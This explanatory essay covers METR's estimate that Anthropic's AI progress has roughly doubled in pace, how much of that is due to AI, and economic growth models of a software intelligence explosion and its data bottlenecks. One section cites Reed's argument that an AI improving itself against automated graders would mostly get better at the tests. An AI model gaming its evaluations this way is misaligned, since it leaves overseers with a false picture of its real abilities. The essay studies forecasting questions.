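Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal records on test scores, training, staffing and AI use. They didn't ask to try the unreleased models, and Anthropic didn't offer.

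Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This applies to well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a gradable result. The public part of the evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that Epoch AI designed. The index combines scores on many benchmarks into one number, which makes it possible to compare models tested on different benchmarks. METR measured how fast this number rose before and after October 2025.

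| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with earlier |
|---|---|
| The team's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, other reasonable ways of analysing it | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| AECI with models from all developers | 1.4 times |

The third row is the most worrying for anyone who wants a precise answer. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) attributes the spread to different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, most of which fit the data about equally well. Capability has no natural unit, so whether a model that goes from solving hard problems to solving very hard ones has taken a big step or a small one depends on the scale. Whether progress is "twice as fast" therefore depends partly on the scale too.

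The lower figure for all developers has at least two possible explanations, and Bot Mutiny reports that METR left both open. Anthropic's older models may have been better than their scores suggested, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

METR was confident enough to rule out one possible cause, faster growth in the computing power used to train the models. A later disclosure is consistent with this. According to the forum thread *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Anthropic stated in December that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 had used no more than 10^26 operations. Another participant pointed out that because the statement covers only "most" of the models, the largest ones, Mythos and Fable, could have used more.

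### What Anthropic withheld

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR states that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic's stated reason was that the details could help other developers move faster. The removed material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what might slow progress. Partway through the work, Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety.

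Readers therefore have to take the central conclusion partly on trust. There is some reason to trust it, since METR disclosed awkward facts about itself, including that one team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic. But the secrecy also seems to have hidden a less reassuring result than the public one. In August, Anthropic's public risk report described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than a doubling. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be above 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators.

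The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial as a measurement, but Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling caused by AI. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### How much of the speed-up is due to AI

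METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026, and called this very uncertain. If the pace has doubled, it would have risen by only about 20% without AI. This guess applies only to October. METR thought other causes probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025, and one employee told the team that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

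For AI to be the main cause of a doubling in the pace of progress, it must be speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Models improve through both larger training runs and better methods. If each used to supply half the progress and training runs are growing no faster than before, methods have to improve three times as fast for overall progress to be twice as fast. Improving methods takes experiments as well as researchers' labour. If the two matter equally and the computing power for experiments is unchanged, tripling the output takes nine times the labour. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises the labour needed further. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, estimates that labour would have to increase perhaps tenfold.

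Anthropic's staff gave a similar figure in informal emoji polls on Slack, saying on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR was right to treat the polls as very loose evidence, because programmers in its 2025 trial thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. In May 2026, METR (2026) had also found that an earlier survey of Anthropic staff provided little evidence because of its small sample and the framing of its questions.

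Tenfold is also far above Kwa's estimate of 2.5. His estimate was for the spring and counted only help with coding, so both figures could be right if AI became much more useful over the summer. Otherwise, something else must have contributed a lot.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks the acceleration came largely from computing power for experiments. METR had ruled out a different explanation, computing power for training models. When AI lets researchers test many more ideas, a sensible company gives them more machines, because each experiment needs computing power. An employee told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more.

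Tadepalli uses Greenblatt's formula. If AI doubles effective labour and Anthropic doubles its experimental computing power to match, the result is

2^0.55 × 2^0.45 = 2

Development is twice as fast, though researchers are only twice as productive, not ten times. Labour accounts for 55% of the acceleration and computing power for 45%. Multiplying labour's share by METR's figure of 80% attributes about 44% of the acceleration to AI.

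The calculation assumes that Anthropic could easily get more computing power. If chips were too scarce for that, AI's share of the work must have been larger. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, reports that AI's share returns to 80% only if the cost of additional computing rises about 2.5 times with each doubling. Chips have been in short supply, but that would be a very steep increase.

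METR and Tadepalli may also be answering different questions. If Anthropic lost its AI tools tomorrow, it would have much less use for the extra machines, and the pace might fall most of the way back to its old level, so in that sense AI could well be responsible for 80%. Without the extra machines, however, doubling labour would have given only 2^0.55, or about 1.5 times the old pace. Tadepalli's number is more relevant to a software intelligence explosion, in which by definition the stock of hardware grows little. A company can shift machines from serving customers to running experiments for a while, but eventually it has to buy more.

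### Longer tasks

METR also tracks AI progress across developers with the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that a model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measure on 20 November with tasks that take people far longer than the earlier ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the horizon had been doubling every four months, and some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

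METR had earlier estimated that the time horizon doubled every seven months. Shortening the doubling time from seven months to four makes growth 1.75 times as fast, which is close to the 1.9 times that METR found with AECI. The comparison is loose because METR changed the tasks in the meantime. A longer horizon also doesn't directly mean faster research, since a model that can finish a long programming task may still choose the wrong task to work on.

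The update included some tasks that call for judgement, and models did worse on those. METR had models design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One would expect these results if training on checkable tasks produced much of the progress. The failure to design useful tests also counts against the idea that AI will soon make its own training environments without people, because designing a good test of AI is much like designing a good environment.

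### A one-time gain or a feedback loop

After the pace of progress doubles, it could continue in very different ways. Suppose a capability index used to rise by 10 points a year, and in the past year it rose by 19. The table shows three ways this might have happened and what each would lead to if it continued.

| What happened | Gain after 6 months | After 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
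| A single jump of 9 points, then the old pace | 14 | 19 | 29 |
| A new steady pace of 19 points a year | 9.5 | 19 | 38 |
| A pace that rises steadily, from 13 to 25 over the first year | 8 | 19 | 50 |

The data are evidence against a single jump. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that someone looking only at released models could see one large step, when Anthropic introduced Mythos, and otherwise the old pace. But Anthropic's newer unreleased models continue along the steeper trend, and adding them raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9.

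The second and third rows are much harder to tell apart. They differ by only 1.5 points after six months in this example, while METR's confidence interval for the pace runs from 1.5 to 2.8 times. The rise from 1.7 to 1.9 is consistent with a growing pace, but it is also well within the uncertainty. A few more generations of models would make the difference obvious, but by then any feedback loop would have been running for some time.

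A lasting change of pace can also have a one-time cause. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's models started improving about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, around the time the company introduced reasoning models. AI agents were too weak then to have caused the speedup. Anthropic's pace doubled a year later. If large-scale reinforcement learning caused OpenAI's speedup, it may also have caused Anthropic's, and neither would require a feedback loop.

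This explanation would account for the lower figure of 1.4 that METR found when it included all developers, since the baseline would already include OpenAI's earlier speed-up. But Anthropic released its first reasoning model in February 2025, well before its pace changed, so the explanation holds only if the gain came later, when the company scaled the method up.

Figures for the whole industry can mislead in a similar way. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (May 2026) reported that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8 times in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing 3 to 4 times a year and Anthropic about 10 times. As Anthropic's share of the total rose, the total grew faster, without either company needing to speed up.

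In early 2026 *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth in time horizons, then about tenfold a year, would slow in 2026 or 2027. It argued that the growth had a one-time cause, because developers had been rapidly increasing the share of computing power they spent on reinforcement learning, and this increase must end once the share is large. METR's November update still found exponential improvement in some capabilities, but the forecast also covers 2027 and could still prove correct.

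A steady pace doesn't rule out a feedback loop either. As Cotra argues, ideas get harder to find, so holding the faster pace takes more and more research effort. If Anthropic's experimental computing and staff aren't growing fast enough to supply that effort, AI must be contributing more each month, and the line on the chart would stay straight only because AI's growing contribution offsets the growing difficulty of finding ideas. In the subtitle of her essay, Cotra concludes that if the acceleration compounds, naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. METR's evidence supports the acceleration much better than it supports the compounding. METR also found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though researchers described "signs of life".

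Anthropic could test for compounding more directly than outsiders can by giving two similar teams of its own researchers the same computing power but different models, last year's best for one team and this year's best for the other. Repeating the test with each new generation of models would also separate AI's contribution from the effects of hiring and extra machines.

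## What growth models imply when data is a limit

METR's figures show that progress at Anthropic has sped up, but not whether it would keep speeding up if AI did all the research. Economists study that question with an equation that compares growth in research effort with the rate at which ideas get harder to find. Most versions leave out data. In versions that include it, progress can still accelerate despite a shortage of human-derived data, but a steadily worsening shortage could easily end the acceleration.

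### The growth equation

Let S be the level of AI software. When S doubles, a developer needs half as much computing power to reach the same capability. The standard model, adapted from the economist Charles Jones's work on innovation, is

growth rate of S = c · E^λ · S^(−β)

E is research effort and c is a constant. λ measures how much extra effort speeds up progress, and β measures how much harder ideas become to find as software improves.

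While people do the research, E grows as fast as companies hire staff and buy machines. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, E rises with S, because doubling software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Substituting S for E gives a growth rate of c · S^(λ−β), so each doubling of S takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. Progress accelerates only if λ is greater than β, that is, if r = λ/β exceeds 1.

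If β = 1 and λ = 1.2, each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the one before, so ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold improvement, take 5.8 times as long as the first. If λ is 0.6 instead, each doubling takes 1.32 times as long as the one before, and ten doublings take 47 times as long as the first.

### Estimates of r

If software has been improving at a steady rate, growing effort must have exactly offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. In that case r is the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of effort.

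*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates r using figures for OpenAI from 2022 to 2025. Each year, the company's spending on computing grew about 3.7-fold and its staff 2.3-fold, while the efficiency of training language models improved about threefold. If computing accounts for two thirds of research effort, roughly its share of spending, r is about 0.96. Measuring effort by the number of published papers instead gave central estimates above 1 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, but the uncertainty was too large to tell whether r is above or below 1.

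Both measures of effort have gaps. Counting papers about language misses ideas from other fields, such as residual connections, which came from computer vision. Counting OpenAI's staff and chips misses academic research, which has probably grown more slowly, so the true r may be higher. More fundamentally, Jones designed his model for economies in which research effort grows by a few percent a year. In an intelligence explosion, it would grow by orders of magnitude within a few years, and the equation puts no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once.

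The growth rate of software is just as uncertain. Epoch AI's Anson Ho, who also co-wrote the OpenAI estimate, now thinks software improves about tenfold a year, with an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold. With OpenAI's inputs unchanged, tenfold growth gives an r of 2.0, and the ends of the range give 0.6 and 3.4. In notes on his own estimate, Davidson arrived at about 3, then lowered it further because each larger generation of hardware may have made new easy ideas available, and that supply would stop if hardware stopped growing.

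In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask whether the present mix of human and AI researchers already sustains an acceleration. They use a return to research of about 1 and measure capability with Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores. On their figures, doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. For the acceleration to sustain itself, those points would have to double research effort, which means raising it by about 15% per point.

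Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI gave engineers little measurable help. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI had sped them up fourfold. That is about 9% per point, compounded, so a doubling of software efficiency would raise research effort by only about half. Anthropic's pace could still have doubled, because its staff and computing power were also growing.

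The fourfold figure is probably too high, which makes the shortfall larger. But 9% is an average over a period, and AI became much more useful towards the end of it, so the latest value could be closer to the threshold. Whitfill and Cunningham (2026), in a July note also called *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describe the calibration as "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

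### Whether more labour can replace computing power

Historical estimates of r come from years when computing power for experiments grew along with staff. In a software intelligence explosion, only the amount of AI labour would grow. Extra labour can partly replace experiments, for instance by working out in advance which of ten ideas is worth testing, but nobody knows to what extent.

A common assumption is that effort equals computing^(2/3) × labour^(1/3). A thousandfold increase in labour then raises effort tenfold, and the effective r is a third of the original. Ho and Whitfill point out that this would bring all their estimates of r below 1.

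A harsher assumption puts a ceiling on what labour can do:

effort = (½ · computing^ρ + ½ · labour^ρ)^(1/ρ)

When ρ is negative, even unlimited labour can multiply effort by at most 2^(−1/ρ). This limit is 32 if ρ is −0.2 and 2 if ρ is −1. As effort approaches the limit, the growing difficulty of finding ideas slows progress, however large r was at the start.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson, of the research group Forethought, considers this one of the strongest objections to a software intelligence explosion. A reader commented on the article's forum version that the ratio of labour to computing in AI research has already varied by orders of magnitude without either becoming a hard limit. Davidson found this fairly convincing and concluded that ρ should be above −0.2, which puts the ceiling above 32. He thought the reply was weaker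 if researchers need experiments almost as large as the training runs of the best models.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* instead replies that a fixed stock of chips could run experiments and training runs faster and faster, because better algorithms have historically made both more efficient. This works if an experiment has to reach a given capability to be informative, but not if it has to use about as much computing as the latest model, unless the developer also uses smaller training runs for its models.

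Smaller training runs could also be a problem because some algorithmic improvements help much more at large scale. Ho describes experiments in which the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed 6.3 times less computing than the older LSTM design in small training runs and 26 times less in runs 30 times larger. Some of the apparent progress from new inventions may therefore come from a few old ones becoming more useful as training runs grow. Davidson accepts that this could plausibly block an explosion. If algorithms would have improved only half as fast without larger training runs, r is half of what people have estimated. With β = 1, λ could then be 0.6 instead of 1.2, and doublings would get longer instead of shorter.

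Ho now thinks a software intelligence explosion is less likely than he did before, but he still puts the chance of software improving 100,000-fold in a year at roughly 15%.

### How much of the measured progress was better data

A developer can also reach a given capability with less compute by training on better data, and most estimates of "algorithmic progress" include this gain. Ho compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years later. If algorithmic efficiency improved tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3's software would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's, but the two designs don't look different enough to account for that. He thinks larger training runs explain part of the gap and better data explains much of the rest.

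Distillation shows how large such savings can be. DistilBERT kept 97% of the abilities of a larger model called BERT and took 3% as much computing to train, though BERT had to be trained first. Ho isn't sure that better data fully explains the gap, because some studies tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still found very fast progress.

Adding data to the growth equation shows why this matters for r. Let D be the work that goes into improving training data, which people have mostly done so far, and let μ measure how much that work speeds up progress:

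growth rate of S = c · E^λ · D^μ · S^(−β)

Suppose λ and μ are both 0.6, β is 1, and E and D have been growing equally fast. An economist who measures only E will conclude that r is 1.2 and predict that each doubling will take 0.87 times as long as the last. If AI takes over the research but can't improve the data, D stops growing and each doubling takes 1.32 times as long as the last. If AI can also improve the data, D rises with S and the economist's prediction is correct.

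Whether models can make their own good training data could therefore determine whether progress accelerates, even if nothing about algorithms changes. No one has a good estimate of μ. Cunningham and colleagues found hardly any figures on what AI companies spend on data, and counts of the companies' staff leave out the doctors and lawyers who write tasks for outside suppliers.

This may be why the same evidence has led to opposite conclusions. In 2025 Ho and Whitfill wrote that they might consider an explosion less likely if most software progress came from better data. In 2026 Ho noted that data-driven progress might depend less on ever larger training runs, so a company might get an explosion just by building better RL environments. The first view makes sense if people have to build the environments, and the second makes sense if AI can build them.

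Cunningham and colleagues add that the answer may depend on the type of data. Better filtering of web pages looks like a one-time gain, whereas AI could continue to help produce tasks and feedback for post-training for much longer.

### A constant handicap and a growing one

Davidson expects AI to have a harder time once human-derived data stops helping much, because it will have to create better data than people can supply and learn techniques that no one has written about. But in Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), he argues that this handicap slows every step by about the same proportion. In his example, AI without the handicap takes 4 months to get moderately beyond human level and only 1 more to reach superintelligence. With the handicap, those steps might take 6 months and 1.5 months, so the second is still four times as fast as the first.

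The arithmetic is correct. If λ is 1.2 and β is 1, each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the one before, even if data problems make every doubling take 50% longer. But if data problems lengthen each doubling by a larger factor than the last, that ratio rises. If the factor grows by about 15% per doubling, the ratio reaches 1 and doublings stop getting shorter. If it grows faster than that, they get longer. The table shows how long each doubling takes if the first would take 10 weeks without a data handicap.

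| Data handicap | 1st doubling | 2nd | 5th | 10th | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 weeks | 8.7 | 5.7 | 2.9 | 58 |
| 50% longer throughout | 15 | 13.1 | 8.6 | 4.3 | 87 |
| 50% longer at first, factor grows 10% per doubling | 15 | 14.4 | 12.6 | 10.2 | 124 |
| 50% longer at first, factor grows 20% per doubling | 15 | 15.7 | 17.9 | 22.2 | 184 |

Progress in the last row is slowing down, yet software still improves a thousandfold in three and a half years.

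A margin of 15% is small. It has the same effect as raising β from 1 to 1.2, and the published estimates of r are uncertain by far more than that. But the margin grows with r. If λ were 2, progress would keep accelerating unless the factor more than doubled with each doubling of software.

Davidson expects a constant handicap because, above the level of the best human data, AI has no human data to draw on at any step. This makes every step harder, so it can't explain why one step would be harder than the one before. That reasoning is sound, but it doesn't show that making data from scratch is equally difficult at every level. Although β already allows for ideas getting harder to find, economists estimate it from a period when people supplied much of the data. Difficulty could rise faster without human data.

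He also considers a more optimistic possibility, that data gets gradually harder to improve as it approaches the best that people can produce. In that case, this difficulty has already been slowing progress, and passing that point would remove it and raise r. He thinks a single slowdown is more likely. The handicap might also shrink because an AI that learned as efficiently as a person would no longer need large amounts of text about each new technique. Overall, he would be surprised if data problems made the explosion take more than twice as long.

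The R-Zero experiments give some evidence that useful self-generated data gets harder to produce as training goes on. The share of self-written problems that didn't repeat an earlier one fell from 29% to 16%, so by the end the model had to write about 1.8 times as many problems to get a new one as it did at the start. R-Zero is a weak guide to what a leading developer would see, because it used small models and had no effective check on repetition.

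In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert expects something similar in AI research generally. He argues that as a company applies more agents and computing power to a problem, the agents repeat one another more, because they are near-copies drawing on the same range of ideas. He therefore expects progress to be closer to linear than exponential. He doesn't make this argument about data, but it would also apply to copies of a model writing training problems.

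The handicap also grows if AI improves everything except data. Cunningham and colleagues describe a temporary "growth spurt" when AI can improve only one of two necessary processes whose costs add up. Suppose producing data and training each account for half the cost of reaching some capability. An AI that only makes training cheaper can never cut the total by more than half, so the spurt ends unless the AI starts making data cheaper too.

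Computing budgets give a rough idea of how large a handicap is plausible. Transformer reports guesses that AI companies use about 20% of their computing power to generate data. If that rose to 40%, a quarter less would remain for everything else. By Greenblatt's rule of thumb, in which research speed is proportional to computing^0.45, research would then be about 12% slower. To make every step take 50% longer, data generation would have to take up about two thirds of all computing power. A constant handicap of Davidson's size is therefore quite severe, and one that kept growing would soon require all the computing power unless better software also reduced the amount needed to generate data.

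### What forecasters assume about data

The AI Futures Project's model has no separate input for data. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) says the model implicitly assumes that data improves in proportion to algorithms. In the equation with D, this is the case where AI can do the data work as well as people did. Lifland guesses that modelling data explicitly would make the forecast dates a little later, at least where developers can't fully rely on synthetic data, and he adjusts his own forecast to allow for this.

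The August version added a delay that the simple growth equation omits. A better training method has no effect until somebody trains a model with it, and accounting for that training time made very fast takeoffs less likely. Halstead also gives a 25% chance that unknown steps that can't run in parallel would make the main part of takeoff last at least six months. Collecting data from slow real-world processes could be one such step.

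The forecasters prefer to set dates by extrapolating how much AI speeds up programmers. In August, Kokotajlo's central guess was that AI made them twice as fast, that the gain over working without AI doubled every five months, and that a company would prefer AI to its entire human coding staff once the speed-up reached 20 times. The gain would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months. That leads to the middle of 2028, the same date Kokotajlo gave in April in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), after previously expecting late 2029. An extrapolation like this includes only the effect data has had so far, while people were still supplying plenty of it.

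In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecasts much earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027, assuming that nobody deliberately slows progress substantially. This is roughly an AI good enough that a company would rather rely on AI alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

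The forecasters changed their dates because METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had doubled in pace and that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. They infer that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7, which put its contribution five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*. In August, they had judged that events were moving at only 70% to 90% of that scenario's speed. The new dates therefore depend heavily on the 80% estimate. With Tadepalli's figure of 44%, the same calculation gives a factor of about 1.4.

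Other forecasts from 2026 vary widely. In February, Kwa's eight-parameter simplification of the AI Futures Project's model, published in METR's *Notes*, predicted that AI would automate 99% of AI research and development in about 2032. In May, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028, according to Cunningham and colleagues.

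Data could affect these dates more than the speed of what follows. Davidson, who doubts that a data shortage would stop an explosion, thinks it might significantly delay the automation of AI research, because there is plenty of data on writing code but much less on choosing good research directions. Reed, who is more sceptical about the explosion itself, also argues that AI needs this data before it can master research. A forecaster who accepts their point should forecast a later start to takeoff, even if progress still accelerates afterwards in the growth equation.

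## Whether self-generated data can teach skills that need real-world feedback

Growth models mostly describe how fast AI gets better at AI research, but an AI that far exceeded people at research might still be a poor negotiator or hospital manager. Self-generated data has helped least with skills like these, because no program can check the results. The main dispute about data is now whether a takeoff would spread beyond work that programs can check. Reed, a former researcher at GovAI, argues that AI will have to learn most skills slowly, on the job. Davidson argues that an AI that was good enough at research would find a way for AI to learn them quickly.

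### Skills that leave no record

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, observes that models get good at whatever they can practise. Mechanize, a company that builds RL environments, says each one takes one engineer about a week and is meant to fix one failure in a leading model. If this kind of training gave models general ability, Reed argues, developers wouldn't need to fix failures one at a time.

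Programming is an exception because code is a record of the work itself. For most other jobs, people have written descriptions and advice but haven't recorded the steps. Claude can write persuasive advice on the card game Dominion, for instance, but isn't great at playing it. Reed compares learning from such material to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. He guesses that teaching models to program would take tens of billions of hours of human labour if the internet had never existed, and thinks most skills are in the position programming would be in then. There is no equivalent of GitHub, for example, for how start-ups negotiated with investors.

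In *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025), a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, describes a dinner conversation in which a biologist said her work involved deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that a model could easily learn to do that. Patel thought this missed the point. He argues that people are valuable because nobody has to build a training pipeline for each small task they do, and such tasks differ between laboratories and from one day to the next.

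Patel also argued that AI companies must expect their models to keep generalising badly, because they pay for environments that teach models to make PowerPoint slides, a skill an AI doesn't need for AI research. He expected most progress beyond human level to come from agents that learn on the job and pool what they learn, which he called a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion". He thought AI might need another 5 to 10 years to learn on the job as well as people do.

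### What a simulation would leave out

If records don't exist, a model might invent its own practice. One of Reed's two objections is that an AI in a closed laboratory couldn't tell whether the practice was working. He notes that human maintainers would reject almost half of the SWE-bench solutions that automatic graders accept, even though programming is one of the easiest fields to grade. An AI that improved itself against such tests would appear to approach superintelligence while mostly getting better at the tests. His title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being good when people make it a target.

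The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, reports that the company Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of the tool's inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. In testing, its predictions could therefore rely partly on the doctor's diagnosis, and more testing on the same records would have repeated the mistake.

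Reed's other objection is that some of the necessary information doesn't exist until people act. He borrows this from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that nobody knows what millions of buyers want until they choose. Reed likewise doubts that a model could design a better drone for Ukraine from start to finish without advice from the front line or the chance to watch prototypes crash. He compares this to playing Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes about 12 hours. He spends weeks preparing a strategy, but it stops matching the game within minutes because the other players do unexpected things.

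The objection about missing information is weaker than it looks, because a simulation can teach a model how to investigate markets without predicting any particular market. A model could practise on thousands of invented markets, each with different buyers, and learn which cheap experiments reveal most about what people want. It would then need real buyers only for the final experiments. The objection about grading is harder to answer, because someone still has to find out whether skill in invented markets carries over to real ones.

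Herbie Bradley, whom Reed credits with earlier versions of this view, adds that AI changes the work people do. If AI takes over routine legal drafting, lawyers will spend their time on other things, and data on their old work won't cover the new work. Bradley concludes that people shouldn't model AI laboratories as "a black box separate from the world".

### Two decades of self-driving

Narayanan and Kapoor's best-known example is the self-driving car. Its development resembled AlphaZero's in some ways, because a better system could drive in more realistic conditions, which produced better data and in turn a better system. But AlphaZero's loop took hours, while the loop for cars took more than two decades because safety limited how far each round could go beyond the last. The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay predicts separate loops for each sector, and sometimes for each organisation,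 because much know-how is unwritten and companies may refuse to share data. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss another cause of delay, which is that people may not want to be guinea pigs while a system's faults are being fixed.

More recent work weakens the example. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Killian, Bowers and colleagues trained a driving system entirely by self-play in simulation. It drove 1.6 billion km, which would take about 9,000 years at an average of 20 km/h. Their simulator produces 42 years of driving per hour on one machine with eight graphics chips, so one such machine could cover that distance in about nine days. The system outperformed the previous best on recorded real-world scenarios without training on any human data.

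A recording can't fully show how other drivers would have responded to a different car. Waymo (2026) therefore emphasises simulations in which the surrounding traffic reacts, and uses them to test its cars on rare events before the cars meet those events on the road. Real driving can't produce enough data on such events, so simulation supplies it. But driving is unusually easy to simulate, since engineers know how cars move and a crash is easy to recognise. Hospital management would be harder, because a simulator would have to predict how nurses react to a new rota.

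Learning to drive also differs from proving that a driver is safe. A teenager needs about 20 hours of practice, according to Transformer, which suggests that much of the delay came from inefficient learning. But suppose human drivers have one fatal crash every 100 million km. A new system would have to drive about 300 million km without one before its makers could be 95% confident that it was at least as safe. A thousand cars, each driving 100,000 km a year, would take three years to cover that distance, however quickly the system had learned. The self-driving case is therefore a good guide to work in which rare mistakes are disastrous, but not to advertising, where a company can try a new slogan and check sales the next day.

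### Davidson's classification

Davidson's essay for Forethought answers most of these points by asking what kind of data is missing and when. He adopts a classification from Bradley:

- **Quantity:** more data of a kind the developer already has, such as extra programming problems of the same difficulty.
- **Quality:** better demonstrations of skills the data already covers.
- **Coverage:** data on skills that are absent, such as how to operate a factory machine.

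He then divides future progress into three phases. AI first matches human researchers, then improves rapidly inside a data centre, and finally learns the jobs in the rest of the economy.

| Phase | Quantity | Quality | Coverage | Delay he expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI comes to match human researchers | Already limits gains from pretraining | Already limits gains from pretraining | Little data on research judgement | Possibly significant |
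| Software intelligence explosion | Not a major problem | No human data above the level of the best people | No human writing on new techniques | Probably less than a doubling of its length |
| AI spreads through the economy | Little needed for each job | – | No data yet on how people do most jobs | Up to about a year in competitive industries |

Reed's examples mostly concern coverage in the last phase, where Davidson agrees that AI will need real-world data. They disagree about how much it will need, and about whether a shortage would prevent the middle phase. Davidson thinks it wouldn't, because an AI company can watch its models fail at actual AI research rather than having to simulate it, write tests for the skills they lack, and train them again. The quantity of data matters little because researchers can reuse the same data in every experiment.

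### The human ceiling and the missing textbooks

Davidson expects two problems in the middle phase. One is a limit on the quality of data people can provide. Companies have improved their data by filtering out bad material and hiring better experts. OpenAI, for example, reportedly paid over 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial models. Once AI is better than any expert, these methods stop working. The AI then has to either think for a long time to produce a better demonstration than any it has seen, or design an environment that teaches it to write better software than anyone has written.

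Davidson thinks self-generated data can teach these skills, because setting a hard problem and checking the answer is easier than solving it. Human experts already build environments that teach models to do things the experts can't. He expects the handicap from lacking the skill being taught to be about the same at every step. He also notes that data in many areas is already close to the best humans can produce, so if progress there hasn't slowed, the handicap is probably small. This argument applies mainly to work that can be checked reliably. An expert who can't tell which of two research programmes will succeed can't easily build an environment that teaches a model to tell.

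The other problem is what he calls the "paradigm tax". Today's models understand the Transformer because people have written millions of posts, tutorials and programs about it. If AI invented a replacement, the only writing about it would be the AI's own. A few reports wouldn't be enough because, according to Forethought, current models learn from 100,000 to a million times as many tokens as a person processes in a lifetime. An AI that matched human researchers on familiar techniques might therefore fall behind them on the ones it had invented. The AI could write itself a large collection of examples, at some cost, or its developer could avoid promising techniques that the AI understood badly.

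Davidson expects the tax to disappear once AI learns efficiently. Thousands of copies could then practise a new technique in parallel and gain ten years' experience of it within a week, which no person can do. But the efficient learning algorithm would itself be a new technique, so AI would have to invent it while the tax still applied. Reed told Transformer that even a very good automated researcher would probably be weaker at inventing new paradigms. In 2025 Patel also found it very implausible that an AI without a child's ability to learn would discover how to build one that had it. Davidson can reply that evolution produced efficient learners without any understanding, and that AI researchers would have great advantages in speed and number. These points make the discovery more likely, but we still don't know whether it would take months or decades.

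### Whether learning algorithms transfer

Davidson is optimistic about the last phase because of the difference between a trained network and the algorithm that trained it. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but the AlphaZero algorithm learned both. The Transformer began as a way to process text and now also works for images, sound and robot control. Human learning evolved for life on the savanna, but people have used it to learn string theory. Davidson infers that a learning algorithm developed on digital tasks would probably work in the physical world too, though the AI would still have to learn each job.

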